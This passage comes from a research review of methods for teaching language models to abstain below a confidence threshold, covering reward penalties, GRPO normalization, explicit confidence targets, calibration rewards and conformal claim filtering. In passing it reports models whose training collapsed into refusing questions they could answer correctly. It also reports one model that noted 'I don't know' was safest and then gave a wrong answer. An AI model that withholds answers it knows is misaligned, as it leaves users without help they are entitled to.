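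TIAR's benefit seems small. It had a better abstention score than the plain ternary reward on 17 of the 31 parts of *AbstentionBench*, with almost the same accuracy, and each result comes from a single training run. The method may also be fragile, since setting the strength of the adjustment to 0.3 instead of 1 made both abstention and accuracy fall sharply.

### The switch at the model's average accuracy

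Bottman and Oblomkov tried to predict which penalties would make a model stop answering. Suppose training could change only a model's overall willingness to answer, without distinguishing between questions. If p is the model's average accuracy when it answers, answering has a positive expected reward when the penalty λ is below p/(1 − p). At penalties below that threshold the model should drift towards answering everything, and at penalties above it towards abstaining on everything.

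The experiments tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the training problems it answered, so the predicted switch from answering to abstaining was at a penalty of λ = 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. Each run lasted 100 steps, followed by a test on 500 new problems. The model had abstained on 2% of these before training.

| Penalty relative to the predicted switch | λ | Threshold | Runs | Abstained after training |
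|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.59 | 0.37 | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 0.8 times | 1.9 | 0.65 | 1 | 3% |
| 1.25 times | 2.9 | 0.75 | 1 | about 6% |
| Four times | 9.4 | 0.90 | 2 | 99% or more |

At four times the penalty at which the switch was predicted, both models abstained on every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. A model that applied a threshold to each problem would have kept answering these. Below the predicted penalty, both models still answered most of the problems on which their chance of success was below the threshold.

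The run at 1.25 times the predicted penalty kept answering because the model got better at mathematics. At that penalty, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining once accuracy passes 75%, which the model did within 40 steps. Accuracy rose by a similar amount in the runs with the smallest penalty, where the model hardly abstained, so the improvement didn't come mainly from abstaining on hard problems.

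Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race. While answering loses points on average, each training step makes answers rarer, but training on the remaining answers also makes the model more accurate. At four times the predicted penalty, the model needed 90% accuracy but reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other before it stopped answering. This may also explain why the puzzle model trained with λ = 10 recovered while the one trained with λ = 20 did not.

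The model trained at 1.25 times the predicted penalty abstained on 11% of the problems that the original model had solved at most five times out of eight, but on only 1% of the others. The experiment places the switch only roughly, between 1.25 and four times the predicted penalty, and it included just one run at each of the two penalties closest to the prediction.

The same arithmetic fits an independent experiment. Jha and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. They trained IBM's Granite 2B and Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Before training, Granite got 46.8% right and Qwen got 67.5% when they had to answer every question.

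| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite abstained | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

Granite went from abstaining rarely to abstaining on most questions as the threshold passed its average accuracy. Qwen's average accuracy was above all four thresholds, and its abstention rose more gradually, never reaching most questions. With the highest reward, Qwen's errors fell to 10.3%, but its correct answers also fell to 48%. A reward of 0.3 made Qwen cautious but Granite useless. The test had only about 100 questions, so the smaller differences mean little, but the contrast between the models is large.

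A model can also get stuck answering every question. On open-ended mathematics, Granite said "I don't know" to only 0.03% of problems before training. Its sampled groups therefore contained almost no abstentions to reinforce, and it ended up answering every problem and getting 66% right. Goldberg foresaw this difficulty. Jha and colleagues tried to avoid it by first fine-tuning the model on examples with 30% of the answers replaced at random by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, that model answered only 61% of problems and got 57% of those right, so its coverage and selective accuracy were both lower than those of the model that never abstained.

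### Why hard questions silence easy ones

GRPO's incentive is specific to each question, so it is odd that models abstain on questions they can answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer an explanation. Let h be the probability that a model answers a given question instead of abstaining. The push that training gives towards answering is proportional to

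h(1 − h) × [q − λ(1 − q)]

The part in square brackets is the expected score for answering. Che and colleagues prove that if the model could adjust h separately for each question, every question would end up on the correct side of the threshold, except those very close to it. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all questions, so training it not to answer hard ones also makes it less likely to answer easy ones. If hard questions dominate the training data, h falls for all questions.

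Once h is low, training has trouble raising it again. The factor h(1 − h) is 0.25 when h is one half but about 0.001 when h is 0.001, so even a question that the model would certainly get right barely raises h. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model does not help, because its effect on h is multiplied by the same factor.

Che and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of trivia questions for which answering everything would lose points. They tracked 500 separate questions that the model could nearly always answer correctly. Within ten training steps, the typical probability of answering one of these fell from almost 1 to less than 0.01 in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so training had stopped it from answering without removing its knowledge. Bottman and Oblomkov likewise found that models that collapsed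 on a logic task still represented the right verdict internally.

Che and colleagues then repeated the runs without the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same. The model kept answering the easy questions throughout. This is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the collapse, although the set-up was somewhat artificial because the model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token, before any reasoning. Che and colleagues did not test refusals in the model's own words.

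A 7-billion-parameter model in the same family also collapsed within ten steps, gave no answers for about 6,000 more, and then recovered. This was a single run, but it suggests that some collapses that seemed permanent in other papers might have been temporary. Bottman and Oblomkov stopped their abstention runs after 100 steps, and Jha and colleagues stopped theirs after at most 500.

A collapse in coverage is easy to miss on the usual training graph of average reward. If answering every question gives a negative average reward, a model that stops answering raises the average to zero, and the curve looks like steady progress. Developers therefore need to track coverage separately.

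### How GRPO can erase the penalty

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a further problem when answers are rare. If seven of eight replies abstain and the eighth is wrong, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether λ is 9 or 1, because a larger penalty increases the standard deviation by the same factor. If the eighth reply is correct instead, its advantage is +2.65. Right and wrong answers therefore count equally whatever the penalty, and the threshold becomes 0.5.

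With λ = 9, the model should abstain on a question it has a 70% chance of getting right. Training pushes it towards abstaining while most replies are answers, but pushes it back towards answering once answers are rare. Che and colleagues show that the two effects balance at roughly one answer per group. How often the model answers such a question therefore depends on the number of replies per group, which developers usually choose based on how much compute it requires.

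Subtracting the average without dividing avoids this distortion, and both Bottman and Oblomkov and *Honesty over Accuracy* used this method. It doesn't prevent the wider collapse, which occurred in Che and colleagues' runs even though they didn't divide either. TruthRL did divide, but its penalty was already 1, so the distortion made no difference.

### When training learns a threshold for each question

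Models seem most likely to learn a useful threshold when the average score for answering is positive, or close enough that improvement during training can raise it above zero. This helps explain why TruthRL worked. With documents in the prompt, the Llama model that answered nearly every CRAG question had a truthfulness score of 20.8, so the average score for answering was positive at a penalty of 1. But a negative average doesn't always make a model stop answering. Without documents, the Qwen model that answered almost everything scored −29.2, yet the ternary version still answered about a third of the questions and scored 16.2.

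The model's ability to tell hard questions from easy ones probably also matters. The logic puzzles differ in the number of people and the complexity of their statements, and a problem with an undefined y has a visible flaw. Grade-school word problems look much more alike, and the model mostly changed its behavior on all of them at once. But none of these experiments varied this factor on its own.

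The models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the tasks had short answers that a program or another model could check. Larger models may be better at separating questions they can answer from those they can't, as Qwen3-4B was compared with Granite 2B, but they could still collapse if the training questions are hard enough. Che and colleagues point out that at least 33 of the about three dozen frontier models tested on AA-Omniscience had negative scores with a penalty of 1. According to their theory, training those models on similar questions with that penalty would at first push them towards not answering.

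A developer who wants a high threshold may do better to raise it gradually. Bottman and Oblomkov tried a gradual approach on a logic task where a safe reply always earns something and a riskier one earns more, but only if a checker accepts it. Models trained first under generous rewards and then under harsher ones gave the riskier, honest reply on 78% to 82% of the relevant test problems, compared with 20% to 47% for models trained under the harsh rewards from the start. They did not test the equivalent for abstention, which would be to start with a small λ and raise it only once the model's accuracy is above the new threshold. Che and colleagues would remove the penalty from training. Their model would always answer and report its confidence, and the threshold would be applied only when people use the model.

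## Can one model use different thresholds?

A developer who trains with a fixed penalty gets a model with a fixed threshold. An assistant that answers both trivia and questions about drug doses would then need several versions, or a way to change its threshold on request. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and his co-authors suggested stating the threshold in the question, which they call an explicit confidence target. The question would include an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above a target t, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, while a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.

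The stated penalty, t/(1 − t), is the λ for which Chow's rule gives t as the right threshold. Changing the target while asking the same questions tests whether a model responds to it. The model should abstain more as the target rises, and at a target of 0.9, at least 90% of the answers it gives should be right.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

*Honesty over Accuracy* describes the broadest trial, which covered 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The prompt set a score of 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. A control prompt allowed abstention but didn't mention points.

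On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained at any penalty. A penalty of 100 calls for a threshold of 0.99. At that penalty, even the model with the lowest error rate in the trial, 6%, would have lost about five points per question on average, while always abstaining would have scored zero. The models also almost never abstained on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. That result reflects less badly on them, because they got 85% to 96% of the problems right, so answering everything was reasonable at penalties of 1 and 5.

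Some models did adjust in the right direction on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of them when the prompt mentioned no penalty and on 20.8% when the penalty was 100, and DeepSeek-V3 went from 1.6% to 10.9%. But the models' accuracy on GPQA ranged from 24% to 74%, so at a threshold of 0.99 they should have abstained far more often.

One GSM8K transcript suggests that a model can notice the risk and still answer. With a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote in its reasoning that the question was ambiguous and that the safest reply was "I don't know". It then gave a number, which was wrong.

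Perhaps models struggle to convert points into a threshold. Terven and colleagues removed that step by telling Qwen3-14B to answer only if its probability of being correct was above a given threshold. On 200 trivia questions, the model answered 78% when the threshold was 0.60 and 75% when it was 0.95. At 0.95, 43% of its answers were wrong.

Other changes to a prompt can greatly change how often a model abstains. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini questions from PopQA, a test of often obscure facts, and varied the points in the prompt. The table adds the threshold that each set of points implies, and its coverage figures are calculated from the paper's reported error and abstention rates.

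| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Implied threshold | Coverage | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 69% | 41.8% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.01 | 75% | 44.5% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.99 | 69% | 42.5% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 43% | 28.5% |

Making the penalty a hundred times larger had almost no effect. A large reward for abstaining did have an effect, but the model still answered 43% of the questions when even a correct answer earned far less than "I don't know". The model seems to have responded to the fact that the prompt favoured abstention, but not to how strongly it did.

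The full I-CALM prompt also asks the model to state its confidence and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions. Without the points it answered 76%, and without the request for confidence only 25%. When simply told to say "I don't know" if unsure, GPT-5 mini answered 29%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 70% and Llama 3 8B 0.2%. So a developer can make a model more cautious by changing the prompt, but has to measure the result on each model because the wording doesn't correspond to any particular threshold.

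A multiple-choice experiment supports the same conclusion, though it is a weaker test of the penalty. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 mathematics questions, so that abstaining was always the best reply. They then looked at the questions each model had consistently answered correctly before the change. A correct answer was worth 4 points, and the penalty for choosing an invalid option was 0.5, 1 or 2 points.

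GPT-5-mini still chose an invalid option 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% of the time at the three penalties, and the other five models' rates changed just as little. The wording of the instruction mattered more. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose an invalid option 9% of the time when the prompt said there might be no valid one, and 31% of the time when it gave only the points. However, the three penalties imply thresholds of 0.11, 0.20 and 0.33, which are all low and fairly close together, so a model with a sensible threshold might also have behaved much the same at all three.

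These tests mostly used small or older models, and newer ones may respond better. But the usual training had no evident way to teach this skill, since its rewards never depended on a number in the prompt.

### Why varying the target in training failed

One remedy is to vary the target during training. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew a random target between 0 and 1 for each training question, stated it in the prompt and set the penalty to match. They called this Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT) and used it to train Qwen3-4B with GRPO on a large set of mathematics problems.

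The model learned to abstain, but it did so about equally often at every target. On competition problems it abstained too much at a target of 0, where a wrong answer is not penalized, and still gave wrong answers at a target of 1. Wu and colleagues concluded that sampling so many targets made it too hard for the model to learn a coherent strategy.

A second attempt did a little better. *Honesty over Accuracy* trained Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics with a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10, chosen at random and stated in the prompt. Abstention rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest stated penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across separate models trained for each penalty. The single model also did slightly worse than one trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five. A model that ignores the number in the prompt is in effect training on that average,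 and it can easily settle on behavior that suits the average penalty.

He and colleagues found a more specific fault in ERT, which is GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the replies in a group earn only two different rewards, a higher one H and a lower one L, and a fraction f of the replies earn H. The group's average is

fH + (1 − f)L

A reply that earns H is therefore above average by (1 − f)(H − L), and a reply that earns L is below average by f(H − L). The standard deviation is

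(H − L) × √(f(1 − f))

Dividing by it gives the two advantages:

- for the higher reward, √((1 − f)/f)
- for the lower reward, −√(f/(1 − f))

The target affects the rewards only through the size of the penalty, and the gap H − L cancels, so the advantages are the same for every target. This is the case, for example, when six of eight replies abstain and two are wrong.

| Target | Penalty | Abstention, with division | Wrong answer, with division | Abstention, without | Wrong answer, without |
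|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 2.25 | −6.75 |

The division makes training discourage the wrong answers equally at both targets. Without it, training would discourage them nine times as strongly at the higher target as at the lower one.

After the division, the penalty still has an effect only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups were rare and became rarer as training went on. Doubling the group size from eight replies to 16 didn't solve the problem. Che and colleagues found the same distortion with a fixed penalty, where it pulls the threshold towards 0.5. When the target varies, the distortion also removes most of the information the model needs to learn to treat targets differently.

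### The fix in RLEC

He and colleagues call their own method RLEC, for reinforcement learning with explicit confidence targets. Its main change is to subtract the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation.

This restores the penalty but creates a new problem, because t/(1 − t) grows without limit as the target approaches 1. It is 9 at a target of 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. A few wrong answers at high targets could then outweigh everything the model learns at low ones. RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards by (1 − t)^b, where b is a number between 0 and 1. If q is the probability that the answer is right, the expected reward for answering becomes

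(1 − t)^(b − 1) × (q − t)

The first factor is always positive, so answering is still the better choice exactly when q is above t. Changing b affects how strongly each target influences training but doesn't change the right decision.

| Target | Correct, b = 0 | Wrong, b = 0 | Correct, b = 1 | Wrong, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | −0.11 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −9 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

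When b was fixed at 0 during training, the model learned early to abstain more at higher targets, but its abstention rate swung sharply. Fixing b at 1 made training steadier, but the model hardly distinguished the targets. One reason may be that when b is 1, a correct answer earns one point more than a wrong one whatever the target. If every reply in a group is an answer, subtracting the group's average reward then removes the target completely, as Terven and colleagues point out about the same reward. RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1 so that the model first learns to distinguish the targets and training becomes steadier later.

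The evidence for this schedule is weaker than the evidence for dropping the division. When He and colleagues put the division back, the model again behaved almost identically at every target. But on the final tests, models trained with b fixed at 0 or 0.5 came slightly closer to their targets than the scheduled model and scored slightly higher overall. He and colleagues chose the schedule mainly because it best preserved accuracy when the model had to answer, and most of that advantage came from one small set of competition problems.

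Removing the division can't be the whole explanation either, because the model in *Honesty over Accuracy* that moved by only 8 points also trained without it. That experiment may have stopped too soon. It ran for 150 steps, while RLEC's main run lasted about 590, and the RLEC model's behaviour at a target of 0.9 separated from its behaviour at lower targets only around the middle of the run.

### Does accuracy meet the target?

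He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 examples. Half were mathematics problems and half were questions about supplied paragraphs, some of which lacked the evidence needed to answer. One example in ten had a target of 0, and the rest had targets drawn evenly from 0 to 0.9. They then tested the model on eight benchmarks at ten targets.

As the target in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the abstention rate of RLEC's model rose from about 19% to 49% and its selective accuracy from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with ERT, with TruthRL's fixed penalty, or with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward hardly changed. Earlier models had also barely responded to the number in their prompts.

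The model's accuracy doesn't reach every target. The lower targets are easy to meet, since at a target of 0.1 the model is right 68% of the time, which already exceeds the next few targets. At 0.9 it falls short by about nine percentage points. He and colleagues also report the average shortfall over the ten targets, counting a target as zero if accuracy meets it. For all the questions pooled, the average is 1.3 points, or 13 in total. The miss at 0.9 accounts for about nine of these, so there must be smaller misses at other targets, most likely at 0.8. A true threshold of 0.9 would give an average accuracy above 90%, so the model is more than nine points below what that threshold would produce.

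The results differ widely between tests, which the pooled figures don't show. The table gives the average shortfall in percentage points for this model and a larger one with 30 billion parameters.

| Test | Accuracy of the 4B model when made to answer | Shortfall, 4B | Shortfall, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 71% | 0.0 | 0.3 |
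| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | 20% | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA (supplied paragraphs) | 68% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (science) | 67% | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 36% | 15.7 | 7.2 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual recall) | 14% | 25.9 | 20.9 |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual recall) | 5% | 38.1 | 36.8 |
| All questions pooled | 57% | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The 9.0 for AIME is probably an artefact. He and colleagues count accuracy as zero when a model gives no answers. A model that met every target up to 0.8 and then abstained on everything at 0.9 would get a shortfall of exactly 9.0, although it did nothing wrong.

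The failures on factual recall are very large. The ten targets average 45 points, so a shortfall of 38 means that most answers were wrong whatever the target. At both sizes, the model would have scored better on the two recall tests by abstaining on every question. On SimpleQA Verified, though, it lost only about half as much as the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards. The failures may be partly due to the training questions, none of which was a plain test of recall. He and colleagues suggest that missing knowledge limits how well the model can separate questions it can answer from those it can't.

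They varied the target in steps of 0.01 on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, where that separation is easier. As the target rose, the model abstained steadily more often, and its wrong answers fell much faster than its right ones. The pattern continued up to 0.95, beyond the highest target used in training. These results are encouraging, but they come from one training run per setting, and the method seems most reliable where a model can check its own reasoning.

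### Reading a confidence and deciding outside the model

A developer can also have the model always answer and use a separate rule to decide whether the user sees the answer. The developer can then change the threshold without any training.

DeepMind's GopherCite, the question-answering system in the 2022 paper on verified quotes, worked this way. It backed each answer with a quotation and declined to answer when a reward model's score fell below a cut-off. Declining the lowest-scoring third of questions raised the share of good, well-supported answers from 80% to 90% on questions people had typed into Google, and from 67% to 80% on requests for explanations. But the score wasn't a probability, so a developer who wanted 90% accuracy had to find the cut-off by trial.

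Later methods train the model to report a probability itself. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the model give an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. The reward is

y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability q of being right, the expected reward works out to 2qc − c², which is highest when c equals q. A model that is right 70% of the time earns 0.49 on average if it reports 0.7, but only 0.40 if it reports certainty. The honest report earns q², so the model also gains by getting more answers right.

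He and colleagues prove that this reward is twice a model's average score over all targets from 0 to 1, if a rule shows its answer whenever c reaches the target. Training a model to report its confidence therefore prepares it for every threshold at once. After the sampled version failed, Wu and colleagues averaged ERT's reward (rescaled to keep it bounded) over all targets and reached the same formula.

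Training with their averaged version raised the chance that Qwen3-4B gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one from 0.72 to 0.90 on 100 very hard mathematics problems. Training on ordinary right-or-wrong rewards raised it to 0.79. Accuracy did not suffer. Wu and colleagues used PPO, an older algorithm that doesn't compare replies within a group, but a related reward also worked with GRPO, so the change of algorithm doesn't explain the success. Giving different rewards to replies with different stated confidences may have helped, because it makes groups with only two reward values less common.

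Reported confidence works less well at high thresholds because the numbers are coarse. He and colleagues' RLCR model reported only multiples of 0.1, so raising the threshold from 0.81 to 0.89 would not change which problems it answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* compares another RLCR model with separate models trained for each penalty λ. The results were close at λ = 1. At λ = 10, where the threshold is 0.91, the RLCR model answered 45% of the problems and got 43% of all problems right, while the model trained for that penalty answered 66% and got 63% right, with about the same number of errors. If this RLCR model also reported only multiples of 0.1, all its answers with a confidence of 0.9 would have fallen just below the threshold.

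Neither RLCR nor RLEC is clearly better. RLEC had the better average score at 30 billion parameters and RLCR at 4 billion, and their curves of errors against coverage were similar at the larger size. The comparison of shortfalls at 4 billion is misleading. RLCR's pooled shortfall is 9.0 points against RLEC's 1.3, but 9.0 is again what a model would get by meeting every target up to 0.8 and giving no answers at 0.9. The RLCR model was probably too cautious at the top target rather than overconfident.

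### A separate selector

The third option is to have a second model judge the first one's answers. The selector that Terven and colleagues trained gave better results on trivia than the model's own recalibrated confidence. They had Qwen3-14B write four answers to each of 2,000 questions, graded all 8,000 answers, and trained a small add-on to the same model to predict the grades using only the question and answer. They then calibrated the add-on's output on another 500 questions.

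As a control, they fitted a simple formula to the model's original confidence using the same 8,000 marks. This did not improve results, so the selector's advantage came from learning something new about the questions and answers, not from the extra marks alone.

They also tried to train the threshold into the answering model with reinforcement learning. The next table compares that model with the selector and with the untrained model, which had the threshold only in its prompt. Each cell gives coverage, then selective accuracy, on the same 200 trivia questions.

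| Target | Prompt only | Reinforcement learning | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 78%, 56% | 30%, 73% | 46%, 84% |
| 0.75 | 78%, 56% | 30%, 73% | 34%, 89% |
| 0.90 | 76%, 57% | 27%, 76% | 10%, 98% |
| 0.95 | 75%, 57% | 25%, 76% | 1%, 100% |

Of the three, only the selector met every target. It was probably too strict at the highest targets, where it released almost no answers. Reinforcement learning made the model much more cautious overall but barely taught it to distinguish between targets. Terven and colleagues also trained a version with the same prompts but a fixed penalty. Between targets of 0.65 and 0.85, its coverage fell by 2.2 percentage points, about the same as the 2.0-point drop when the penalty followed the target.

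The version whose penalty followed the target scored better on average than the fixed one. But each had only three training runs, and the fixed version scored better in one of the three pairs. The 99% interval for the difference ran from −0.022 to 0.084, so the experiment doesn't show whether the varying penalty helped.

It also isn't strong evidence against training thresholds into a model. Each run used only 504 questions, and the reward was the same as RLEC's with b fixed at 1, the setting that also failed for He and colleagues. Still, the selector's three training runs took under two hours in total, compared with nearly 24 hours for the 12 reinforcement learning runs.

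The selector's main weakness is that its calibration did not carry over to other questions, as its results on NQ-Open showed. RLEC had the same problem with factual recall, so a selector outside the model still needs to be tested on the subject where people will use it.

### When nobody states a threshold

Most people who ask a chatbot a question don't state a confidence target, and few could say whether they want 0.8 or 0.9. This is a serious objection to explicit targets for a general assistant, which would have to infer the stakes from the conversation. It matters less for a medical or legal product, because the company that builds it can put a number in its instructions to the model.

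The right threshold depends on more than the subject of the question. Zong and colleagues give the example of someone injured in an accident who asks a friend how long they have to file a claim. A friend who knows the law only from television should say "I don't know", but one who has just filed a case in the same court might reasonably answer, especially if the deadline is close and the injured person can't afford a lawyer. Not answering then also risks harm, so the threshold should be lower.

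The prompt experiments provide little evidence that models already make such adjustments. The 11 models in *Honesty over Accuracy* never abstained on medical questions but sometimes did on graduate science, which suggests that they responded to difficulty rather than subject. This is weak evidence because a wrong answer to an exam question doesn't harm a patient, so a model that judged the stakes well might have treated the two sets alike.

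All of these experiments gave the model the stakes as a number, so they tested whether it can act on a threshold, not whether it can choose one. To test whether it can choose one, researchers could ask for the same drug dose in a pub quiz and on a hospital ward, without stating the stakes as a number in either prompt. If a model or a separate program could infer an appropriate target from such cues, RLEC's results suggest that a suitably trained model could follow it, at least in mathematics.

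A model that reports a probability doesn't have to infer the user's stakes, which people usually know better than the model does. But the probability has to be accurate for the subject in question. Wu and colleagues trained their model only on mathematics. On SimpleQA, it answered 6% of the questions correctly, and its confidence was still off by about 46 percentage points on average. Someone who applied a sensible threshold to its reported confidence would still have accepted many wrong answers.

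## Long answers that mix true and false claims

A short answer is right or wrong, so a model with low confidence in it can only give it, hedge it or withhold it. A long answer, such as a biography, may contain dozens of claims, some very likely to be correct and others close to guesses. Withholding the whole biography to avoid the false claims would also remove the true ones. The model can instead handle each claim separately. For example, it can state a birth date plainly, mark it as uncertain, give only the decade, or leave it out.

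For long answers, precision is the share of claims that are true, and recall is the share of the facts the reader wanted that the answer includes. Suppose that a reader wants 20 facts about someone, that a model drafts 30 claims, and that every true claim is one of the wanted facts.

| Version of the reply | Claims | True | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full draft | 30 | 19 | 63% | 95% |
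| Without the ten most doubtful claims | 20 | 16 | 80% | 80% |
| Only the ten surest claims | 10 | 9 | 90% | 45% |

Dropping the ten most doubtful claims removes seven false claims and three true ones, while dropping the next ten removes three false claims and seven true ones. If each true claim adds 1 to the score and each false one subtracts λ, the first cut raises the score when λ is above 0.43, and the second only when λ is above 2.3. This method applies Chow's rule to each claim.

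### How claim-checkers score a reply

Checking long replies by hand is slow, so most research uses automatic checkers. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones. FActScore, an early checker for biographies, uses a language model to split the reply into statements that each contain one piece of information. SAFE (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2024) covers other subjects. It also rewrites vague references such as "he" so that each claim makes sense alone, and discards claims irrelevant to the question. VeriScore extracts only claims that someone could verify. In Amatya and colleagues' tests, it compared each claim with ten web search results and marked it as supported or not.

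If S of a reply's T claims are supported, precision is S/T. Recall is harder, because nobody has a list of everything a good reply should contain. Wei and colleagues replaced the list with a target number of facts, K:

recall = S/K, or 1 if S is greater than K

The F1@K score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Until the reply reaches the target, this simplifies to

F1@K = 2S/(T + K)

The choice of K determines which version of the invented biography scores best.

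| Version of the reply | F1@8 | F1@20 | F1@60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 claims | 0.78 | 0.76 | **0.42** |
| 20 claims | 0.89 | **0.80** | 0.40 |
| 10 claims | **0.95** | 0.60 | 0.26 |

The choice of K therefore implies a confidence threshold for adding claims. While S is below K, adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being true is more than half the current F1@K. For the 20-claim version, that threshold is 0.4 when K is 20 and 0.2 when K is 60, so adding a claim that is 30% likely to be true raises the expected score only when K is 60. Until the reply has K true claims, the threshold can't exceed 0.5, which is far too low for a subject like drug dosing. After that, recall can't rise any further, so another claim helps only if it is more likely to be true than the reply's average claim.

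*HalluLens* (2025) reports Wei and colleagues' results for targets of K = 64 and K = 178 facts. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5, which suggests that it gave about 39 true facts per reply. GPT-4 Turbo's F1 score was 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178.

Wei and colleagues based K on the lengths people prefer. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in the replies of the models under test, so K depends on how much those models write, not on what a reader needs. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models could shift the F1@K of identical replies by more than 0.1.

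### Removing claims until a guarantee holds

Someone who wants reliable replies could instead fix the acceptable error rate and let the length vary. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) do this in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* using conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past examples to set a cutoff. They set a target for the share of replies in which every remaining claim is true.

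GPT-4 writes a reply and splits it into claims. It then writes five more replies to the same question, and each claim gets a score based on how many of them support it. To set a cutoff for these scores, people check the claims in a set of calibration replies, and the method finds the lowest cutoff for each reply above which no false claims remain. With 50 calibration replies and a target of 80%, the method uses the 41st lowest of the 50 cutoffs for all future replies. If a new question comes from the same mix as the old ones, the lowest cutoff that would work for its reply is equally likely to fall in any of 51 positions relative to those 50, so the chosen cutoff is high enough with a probability of at least 41/51, or just over 80%. GPT-4 then rewrites the claims that score above the cutoff as a normal reply.

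This target is much stricter than 80% precision. If a reply contains ten independent claims that are each 95% likely to be true, it has only a 60% chance of containing no errors.

Mohri and Hashimoto checked replies to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. Their method removed around half of the claims in biographies, and the share of biographies that were fully correct rose from about 25% to about 80%. On questions that people had typed into Google, the share of fully correct replies rose by about 15 percentage points, with a quarter of the claims removed. On mathematics problems, a similar gain required removing only a tenth of the claims. For one obscure athlete, the method removed every claim and the reply recommended a search engine, so the method can still withhold a whole answer when no claim passes.

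These are good results for a method that needs no training, but the guarantee holds only on average. If nine in ten questions are trivia and the rest are medical, the system could meet an 80% target with 84% of trivia replies and 44% of medical replies fully correct. A small calibration set also makes the cutoff unreliable. When Mohri and Hashimoto set the cutoff on half of their examples and tested it on the other half, the share of correct replies varied between splits with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

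Their theory also covers making a claim vaguer. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is safer than naming the farm, because it is true wherever in Kentucky he was born. But the version they tested only deletes claims, which can break an argument if a later step depends on a deleted claim. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to require that the remaining claims also be coherent.

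### Putting the doubt into the text

An answer can include a doubtful claim if it also indicates how doubtful the claim is. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to write such answers in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can answer related questions with confidence that matches how often they are right.

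The researchers first had the model write several paragraphs on the same topic. Claude 2 merged these into one paragraph whose stated confidence reflected how often each claim had appeared, and the model was fine-tuned on the results. The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote a paragraph and a simulated reader used it to assign probabilities to possible answers to a trivia question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. It is −0.69 if the reader gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, but −3.0 if a confident falsehood leads the reader to give it only 0.05. Because the reward depends on the reader's forecast, it avoids the bias against hedging that many reward models have.

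The comparison model had reinforcement learning for correct answers only.

| Test | Accuracy, comparison | Accuracy, calibrated | Calibration error, comparison | Calibration error, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, simulated reader | 63.3% | 64.7% | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Trivia, human readers | 59.6% | 60.1% | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Science exam questions | 56.1% | 56.9% | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Biomedical questions | 38.0% | 38.9% | 0.62 | 0.34 |
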